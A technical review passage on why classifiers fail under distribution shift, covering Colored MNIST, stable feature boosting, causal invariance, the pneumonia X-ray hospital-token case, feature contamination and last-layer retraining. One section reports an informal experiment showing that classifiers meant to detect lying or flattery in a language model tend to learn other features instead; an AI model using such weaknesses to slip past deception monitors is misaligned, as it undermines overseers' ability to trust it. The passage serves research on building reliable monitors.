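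Nastl and Hardt accept this theory and dispute only how often its assumptions hold. One reason they suggest why using all features might work best is that, if environments are reweighted versions of each other, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. If the weights can also depend on the label, Colored MNIST is a counterexample, because its test environment contains the same combinations of shape, colour and label as its training data, but in different proportions.

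Colored MNIST also shows that the best choice for average accuracy can differ from the best choice for the worst case. If a share $p$ of future environments are reversed and the rest resemble the pooled training data, following colour has an average accuracy of $85 - 75p$ per cent, which beats the 75% for shape as long as $p$ is below about 13%. At $p = 5\%$, a company that wants to minimise its total errors should follow colour, at 81% against 75%, but anyone working in one of the reversed environments would then see nine errors in ten predictions.

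In TableShift, some robustness methods narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new environments but also lowered accuracy in the familiar ones, so a small gap is not a good goal in itself.

### Re-fitting a cue without labels

The choice between using a cue as it was in training and throwing it away is not exhaustive. In the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy for anyone who knows that it has reversed. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose stable feature boosting, which relearns the meaning of a cue from unlabelled test data:

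1. Train a predictor on the stable features alone, and make sure that its probabilities are calibrated, so that 75% means right three times in four.
2. Use it to give each test example a provisional label, drawn at random with the predicted probability.
3. Train a second model to predict the provisional labels from the cue.
4. Correct that model for the errors in the provisional labels.
5. Combine the two predictions.

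Write $\hat Y$ for the provisional label, $X_S$ for the stable features and $X_U$ for the cue. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that receive the right provisional label. One can estimate both from the stable predictor's own probabilities. The correction in step 4 is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

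and step 5 adds up log-odds:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U) = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid X_S) + \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid X_U) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1)$$

In Colored MNIST, shape gives one label a probability of 75% for every image, so a provisional label drawn from the shape's probabilities matches the true label 62.5% of the time. Among red images in the test environment, 40% receive the provisional label 1. The correction turns this into $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$, the true share of red images there with label 1. For a red digit whose shape suggests label 1, combining shape and colour gives label 1 a probability of 25%, so the prediction follows the reversed colour rather than the shape. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error by four, so the correction needs a lot of unlabelled data when the stable predictor is weak.

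In the experiment, accuracy in the test environment rose from 70.6% before this adaptation to 88.1% after it. A model trained on labelled data from that environment reached 89.9%.

The derivation requires the stable features and the cue to be independent given the label. This holds in the original Colored MNIST, because the colour depends only on the final label. It fails in the version where colour follows the digit and the labels flip afterwards. If colour matches the digit 90% of the time, 70% of the provisional labels on red images are 1, and the corrected probability is 130%. The algorithm caps this at 100% and follows colour, which is right 70% of the time, whereas shape alone would have been right 75% of the time. The training procedure includes a penalty meant to exclude such cues, but it may fail. An estimate well outside the range from 0 to 100% is a useful warning that the independence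 assumption does not hold.

Adaptation can still help when the independence condition is violated. Eastwood and colleagues built one dataset that violates it, and adaptation raised accuracy there from 74.9% to 88.6%. On the four styles of PACS, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points, though nobody knows whether the condition holds there. On Camelyon17, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. Step 1 is probably the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because it requires a stable and calibrated predictor, which invariance methods often fail to produce.

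### A few labelled examples from the target

A few labels from the environment where the model will be used can replace some of these assumptions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how many labels this takes for linear regression. Their example is skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in the target population because skin tones differ, and nobody knows whether the other changes too. The invariant features could therefore be the causes alone or the causes and the second symptom.

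In the numerical version, the label is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the label plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. The first symptom shifts by $t$ in the target population, but the second does not. The table gives each model's mean squared error in the target population after training on plentiful source data.

| Features used | Error | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
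|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and second symptom | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model that uses every feature gives the first symptom a weight of one third, so a shift of $t$ moves its prediction by $t/3$. It predicts better than the model using the larger invariant set until $t$ reaches $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.2$, and better than the model using only the causes until $t$ reaches about 2.4.

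Someone who doesn't know $t$ can use target labels to choose between the models. What matters is the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target error between the best candidate and a worse one. Kostin and colleagues prove that, when the best candidate is close enough to optimal and source data are plentiful, the number of target labels $n_Q$ has to satisfy roughly

$$n_Q \gtrsim \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

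and also has to exceed a minimum that grows a little faster than the number of features. For two candidates they prove a matching lower bound: with fewer than about $1/\Delta$ labels, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one. Simply picking the model with the lowest error on the target examples may take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ labels. Their procedure instead fits a model to half the target data and drops every source-trained candidate that disagrees with it too much. It then repeatedly averages the remaining candidates on the other half and drops those far from the average. If no candidate survives the first step, it returns the model fitted to target data, so bad source data cannot do much damage.

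Large shifts favour causal knowledge for two reasons. The error of models that use a shifted symptom grows with $t^2$ while the error of invariant models stays fixed, so there is more to gain. The margin between the two kinds of model also grows, which makes the bad models easier to spot. The margin between the full model and the larger invariant set is 0.83 at $t = 3$ and 0.083 at $t = 1.5$, so telling them apart takes about ten times as many labels at $t = 1.5$, but a wrong choice there adds only 0.083 to the error. The margin between the two invariant sets is always one half, so a larger shift does not help in deciding whether to trust the second symptom.

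Medium shifts caused the most trouble in simulations. With four target labels, the procedure did worse than the larger invariant set, and its performance fell further as the number of candidates grew. Eight labels removed much of the difference. At large shifts, the procedure selected the right model even when it had to choose from every possible subset of the four features. Trying every subset would be impractical with many more features, but knowing part of the causal graph would reduce the number of candidates.

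These guarantees cover linear models with bounded data. They hold even if no candidate is truly invariant. But if the process that produces the label changes a lot between the populations, every candidate may do badly, in which case the source data bring no gain. Real data may not yield any invariant candidates. In an experiment on gene activity, no set of features passed the invariance test, so Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 subsets.

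### Bounding the worst case

Jalaldoust and colleagues describe a middle course between using every feature and keeping only the causes of the label, which they call partial transportability and which needs no target data. The user draws a causal graph and marks which mechanisms may differ between each source and the target. An algorithm then searches all the models that fit both the graph and the source data for the one in which a given classifier does worst, which gives an upper bound on the classifier's error in the target. A second algorithm looks for the classifier with the lowest such bound. That classifier can use an effect of the label if the graph shows the mechanism behind it as unchanging, and it need not discard a feature just because it is unstable.

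A bound on worst-case target error can reveal a risk that is not apparent from good source results. In one example, a single feature $x$ is either 0 or 1, and a hidden variable may affect both $x$ and the label. The classifier predicts the opposite of $x$ and is wrong about 10% of the time in the first source and less often in the second. The target has the same mechanism for the label as the first source and the same mechanism for $x$ as the second. In the first source, 72% of examples have $x = 1$ and label 0. These examples fit a rule in which the label is the opposite of $x$, but they also fit one in which their label would have been 0 whatever $x$ was. In the target, as in the second source, $x$ is 0 in 86% of cases, and the classifier predicts 1 for all of them. If the second rule is true, most of those predictions are wrong, and the worst-case error across the possibilities is about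 96%.

The bound can be far too optimistic if the graph wrongly omits an arrow, and it is too loose to use if the graph allows everything to change.

### A decision rule

1. **Keep every feature whose relation to the label should hold in the target, whether or not it is a cause.** Restricting a model to the few causes one is certain of did badly in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.
2. **If the expected shift is small, keep the unstable features too.** In simple linear examples, a cue is worth using until it has lost about half its strength. Past data from different years or sites can show how far it tends to move.
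3. **If there are labelled target examples, let them decide.** Compare the full model, the candidate invariant models and a model trained on the target data alone. When there are too few labels to separate two candidates, their average errors are probably similar, so choose the one with the better worst case.
4. **If the target data have no labels, consider re-fitting the cue.** This requires a calibrated stable predictor and a good reason to think that the cue is independent of the stable features given the label. Even a few dozen labels are worth collecting to check the result.
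5. **If there are no target data, weigh the cost of the worst case.** Suppose the cue adds $g$ points of accuracy in ordinary environments and costs $l$ points where it fails. If errors in different environments can offset each other, keep the cue as long as it fails in less than a share $g/(g+l)$ of them. If they cannot, as when each hospital's patients depend on the model working at that hospital, discard the cue unless a causal graph that experts trust puts an acceptable limit on the error.

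## Judging whether a cue is spurious and whether it caused the failure

Discarding a cue makes sense only if the cue is spurious and the model's reliance on it caused the drop in accuracy. But researchers mean several things by "spurious", and a model can fail on new data without relying on a spurious cue.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause rather than from one variable causing the other. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night are spuriously correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, but brightness would still help predict the tides. Bell and Wang (2026) give this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, then ask what machine-learning researchers object to in practice. Only 12 of the 287 papers they read (4%) appealed to causality. The common objections were practical,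 and some papers raised more than one.

| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |

Each objection depends on a further judgement. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a fish often photographed in the hands of the person who caught it. The person is irrelevant only because the task allows one label per picture and "angler" is not one of the labels. The appeal to human vision is also problematic. Bell and Wang point out that some findings about visual perception differ between societies, and that many AI systems are supposed to outperform people.

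### The metal token

Bell and Wang's main example is a pneumonia model that, they say, learned to recognise the metal token technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. In the original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the token stood out in heat maps of a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. They inferred that a pneumonia model could exploit such marks, because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another.

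Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

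Most of the model's drop in AUC at Indiana comes from an inflated score on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test, rather than from a failure at the new site. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as those at the hospitals it had trained on.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that relying on the hospital as a cue did harm. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

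| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, the model did better on the combined test and worse on the Indiana data. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

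Suppose that a pneumonia model does use the token. Bell and Wang raise all four objections to it but do not propose a fix for each. Taken alone, each objection leads somewhere different:

| Objection | Applied to the token | Natural fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hold on new data | Another hospital may use similar tokens but have a different rate of pneumonia | Equalise the rates across training hospitals, then test elsewhere |
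| Irrelevant | The token is not part of the lungs | Mask everything outside the lungs |
| Not what a human would use | A radiologist would look for signs of disease | Train on areas that radiologists have marked |
| Harmful | The model may miss patients at hospitals where pneumonia is rare | Set a separate alarm threshold at each hospital, so that the model catches the same share of cases |

These fixes can conflict. Masking the token probably doesn't hide the hospital, because in NIH images an average of 36 of the 49 regions that Zech and colleagues examined were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify the hospital, but equalising the rates is meant to make that information useless. If the model will only ever run at the two training hospitals, and their rates stay the same, the objection that the cue will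 fail on new data does not apply. The hospital's rate is then a sensible starting estimate, just as a patient's history helps doctors interpret an X-ray.

### What a definition by invariance leaves out

Defining a spurious cue as one whose relation to the label changes across environments makes the objection about new data precise. Two people who agree on a list of environments can determine whether a cue is spurious by measuring that relation in each one, without agreeing on what is relevant or how people see. The definition also connects spuriousness to a practical concern, the worst error a model could make in those environments.

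But under this definition, a disagreement about whether a cue is spurious becomes a disagreement about what belongs on the list. If the list contains only Mount Sinai and the NIH at their present pneumonia rates, the token's relation to pneumonia is stable. The token becomes spurious when someone adds a hospital that uses the same token but has a different rate.

A stable cue can also be harmful. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects toxic comments. People often direct abuse at minority groups, so a mention of such a group may predict toxicity in every environment. A model that relies on such mentions will flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". The chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs are a similar case.

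A network can fail when a feature changes, even if that feature is unrelated to the label everywhere. Such a feature cannot be spurious under the definition, because its relation to the label never changes.

### Failure without a spurious cue

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, call this mechanism feature contamination. (They are a different team from Zhang, Li and colleagues, who wrote about causal graphs for images.) In their model, the label $y$ is −1 or 1, and each input combines core features with background features:

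$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j\, m_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\, m_j$$

Each $m_j$ is a separate direction in the input, and each $z_j$ is a random strength that does not depend on the label. All the strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 in testing. The core features determine the label and never change, so a model that ignored the background would lose no accuracy.

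A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units does not ignore it. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one, and training adjusts its incoming weights only on examples that activate it. Early in training, many units come to respond mainly to one class. The pull on such a unit's weight for background feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\, z_j\big]$$

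Suppose the classes are equally common, the average strength is 0.5, and the unit is active for 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, whatever the background. The two classes then contribute 0.2375 and −0.0125, for a net pull of 0.225 towards the background feature. In a linear network every unit is always active, so the contributions are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks learn the background feature in this way and that linear networks essentially do not.

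The background weight does no harm until the background changes. If a unit receives 1 from the core features and 0.5 from the background, reversing the background lowers its input from 1.5 to 0.5. If the background contributed more than 1, reversing it would switch the unit off, and the unit's evidence about the core features would be lost. The theorem shows that training loss approaches zero while test loss stays large. It doesn't establish how many predictions become wrong, because loss also rises when predictions stay correct but become less confident.

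The experiment that led to this theory used CLIP, which does well on many unfamiliar kinds of images. Zhang and colleagues trained a new network of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal features on in-distribution images, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features. The copy was about as accurate as CLIP in-distribution, but on variants of ImageNet it gained only about half of CLIP's advantage over standard models with the same in-distribution accuracy. On camera-trap images and DomainNet, it gained less than half.

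They argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, since any in CLIP's features should harm both networks equally. But the copy could rely on a spurious cue that CLIP does not use. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, the copy can reproduce CLIP's features for "cow" by detecting grass, even if CLIP itself detects the animal.

Other experiments change the background more directly. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the style of a picture, heat maps showed the copy responding less to the object. They also surrounded CIFAR-10's small photographs with red pixels unrelated to the label, and a visualisation of the network's features showed clear colour differences. The mechanism might also explain why Nagarajan and colleagues' network failed on tinted photographs of cats and dogs. But heat maps and visualisations are weak evidence of cause, and the proof covers only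 a small network.

### Good features with the wrong weights

A network may also learn the right features but give them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

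| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on such pictures, so the other networks could recognise birds almost as well. They failed on ordinary pictures because the background outweighed the bird. The result also limits how much feature contamination can explain here, because none of their training pictures had a grey background, yet the change didn't weaken their response to the bird enough to matter.

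If the last layer's weights are the problem, retraining only that layer on balanced data should help. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% reached by GroupDRO, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data.

The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Waterbirds alone doesn't show that ERM learns the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an image that was harder to classify in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy if the images there were other digits or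 clothing, but not if they were cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of training pictures, a new last layer was enough to recover all three kinds of image.

Retraining the last layer also has limits on larger tasks. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard network followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining only the last layer raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on pictures without their original textures raised it to 81.4%.

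*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports a different limit, using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without one from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the units it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and no choice of last-layer weights can separate two features that share a unit.

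Those accuracies may depend on a new cue. No real pictures of malignant lesions with patches existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant pictures for validation and 479 for testing. After retraining on balanced validation data, the network was 98.6% accurate on malignant lesions with pasted patches, well above its accuracy on those without. If pasted patches look different from real ones, the new last layer could have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer.

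### When invariant features are enough

Training may also have discarded something the model needed. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* that an invariant feature may be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. Every cow has four legs, for instance, but so does every camel. A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. A black-and-white coat might identify cows perfectly in one country's photographs but be absent from the brown cows in another's.

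Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, apply the same two words to training itself. They ask what must be true of a model that is optimal in every environment, and find two necessary conditions. The model must be optimal in each training environment, and its representation $g(X)$ must keep all the information that the input contains about the invariant features $g_c(X)$:

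$$I(g(X);\, g_c(X)) = I(X;\, g_c(X))$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The representation may contain other things as well, so this is a weaker demand than keeping invariant features alone.

Being optimal in the training environments becomes sufficient if any one of three further conditions holds:

- The representation contains only the invariant features.
- The training environments cover every combination of invariant and spurious feature values.
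- The model stays optimal under every transformation of the input that leaves the invariant features unchanged.

Nobody can check these conditions with only a few training environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that most methods try to meet one of them but violate a necessary condition in doing so. Feature matching can do this when label frequencies differ between environments, and an information bottleneck can do it by discarding redundant invariant features. In their PACS experiments, raising the weight of the bottleneck penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed accuracy on photographs (97.7% to 97.5%) but lowered it on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. Sketches have no colour or texture for the model to use if it has kept too little information about shape.

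This would also explain why averaging several networks works well, since different networks are likely to retain different features. Vuong and colleagues offer that explanation as an intuition rather than a theorem. Their method matches features only among images for which the model predicts the same label. It averaged 64.6% on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 62.6% for DANN, which matches all images together. The difference fits the theory, but it is modest and could have other causes.

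The account assumes that the training data cover all values of the invariant features, that data are unlimited, and that those features are fully informative. It does not apply to the original Colored MNIST because the third assumption fails: the best predictor in each environment uses colour. The best predictors for training and testing use colour in opposite ways, so no model is optimal in every environment.

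### Training data that contains the test domain

Success on a supposedly new domain can be as misleading as failure, because the model may have seen similar examples in training. CLIP classifies sketches and paintings well, but its training data came from the web, which contains many of both. Its accuracy on them doesn't by itself show that it has learned shapes that hold across styles.

This explanation remains possible despite an earlier study that seemed to rule it out. In that study, CLIP remained robust without the training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues rely on that result when they dismiss overlap as the reason that CLIP outperformed its copy. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later examined the pruned data and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million pictures were still renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and the like,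 so removing near-copies of the test pictures had left most of that domain in place.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions, and used the classifiers to build training sets with known proportions of each. They then trained CLIP from scratch several times, each time on 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on the test sets after they removed pictures of the wrong kind.

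| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When its training data contained no renditions, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures, so adding more photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

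The experiment shows that CLIP's success on renditions depended on having seen renditions, but not why a model trained on photographs fails on them. Sketches contain lines and shapes that no photograph has, so the failure could come from a lack of support overlap. They also lack the textures that go with each object in photographs, so it could come from reliance on texture. Adding renditions to the training data fixes both problems, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the failure.

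### Predicting which cue a classifier will follow

An informal experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested whether it is possible to predict which cue to suspect before a model fails. It covered 37 features of text, and each comparison used two features that always coincided in the training texts. For example, all the code had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. The test texts reversed this pairing, with prose in Spanish and code in English, and the trained classifier classified them by language.

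Each feature received a single strength score, similar to a chess rating, and the difference between two scores predicts which feature the classifier will follow and how firmly. For pairs of features not used to calculate the scores, the prediction was right 92% of the time when training adjusted the whole model, and 97% for linear classifiers fitted to the model's internal activity. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest, while lying and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lying or flattery is therefore likely to learn a different feature if the training data allow it.

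A feature's strength depends on the training method, and the rankings from training the whole model agreed only loosely with those from training linear classifiers. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually helped when the whole model was trained, but hardly affected the linear classifiers. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, with the intended label, was enough to correct the other in 69% of pairs. AI agents wrote most of the code and nobody reviewed it in detail, so the figures are provisional. A feature's strength indicates only which of two features a classifier would rely on if they coincided in training, not whether that feature caused a particular failure.

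### Tests that separate the explanations

Three experiments can narrow down the cause of the failure. One changes only the suspected cue in the test inputs, another retrains only the last layer on balanced data, and the third removes the test domain from the training data. The table shows the expected result of each.

| Explanation | Change only the cue | Retrain the last layer | Remove the test domain from training |
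|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a spurious cue too much weight | Predictions move towards the label that the cue suggests | Most of the lost accuracy returns | No consistent effect |
| Changes in the background weaken useful features | Confidence falls, even for backgrounds unrelated to any label | Partial recovery at best | Accuracy may fall, because training covers fewer backgrounds |
| The model never learned enough invariant features | Accuracy stays low even with a neutral cue | Little recovery | Accuracy may fall further |
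| Good results came from familiar data | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy on the supposedly new domain drops sharply |

Each experiment needs a control because editing a picture can itself lower accuracy. Some test pictures should therefore get a new background of the same kind as the old one. Testing both a neutral background and one associated with the wrong label in training is also useful. If only the misleading background causes errors, the cue probably caused the failure.

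A last layer retrained on balanced data should be compared with one retrained on equally many unbalanced examples, since new data can help for other reasons. If a group is so rare that its pictures have to be constructed, pictures in every class should be edited the same way, or the editing becomes a cue. Researchers who remove training data that overlaps with the test set should remove the whole domain, not only near-copies of the test pictures. They should also train a comparison model on an equally large random sample, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did.

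A model can have several of these problems together, and a cue can be hard to isolate. Covering the metal token would be a poor test of the pneumonia model, because other parts of the X-ray also reveal the hospital. Even if the predictions stayed the same, the model might still be using the hospital's identity. Equalising the rate of pneumonia across the training hospitals avoids this difficulty, because it makes every sign of the hospital uninformative about pneumonia, including signs nobody has noticed. However, it would not correct a difference in labelling. Mount Sinai's labels counted X-rays on which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so part of the apparent difference between hospitals may come from what counted as a case. Checking this would require relabelling a sample from each hospital by the same standard.
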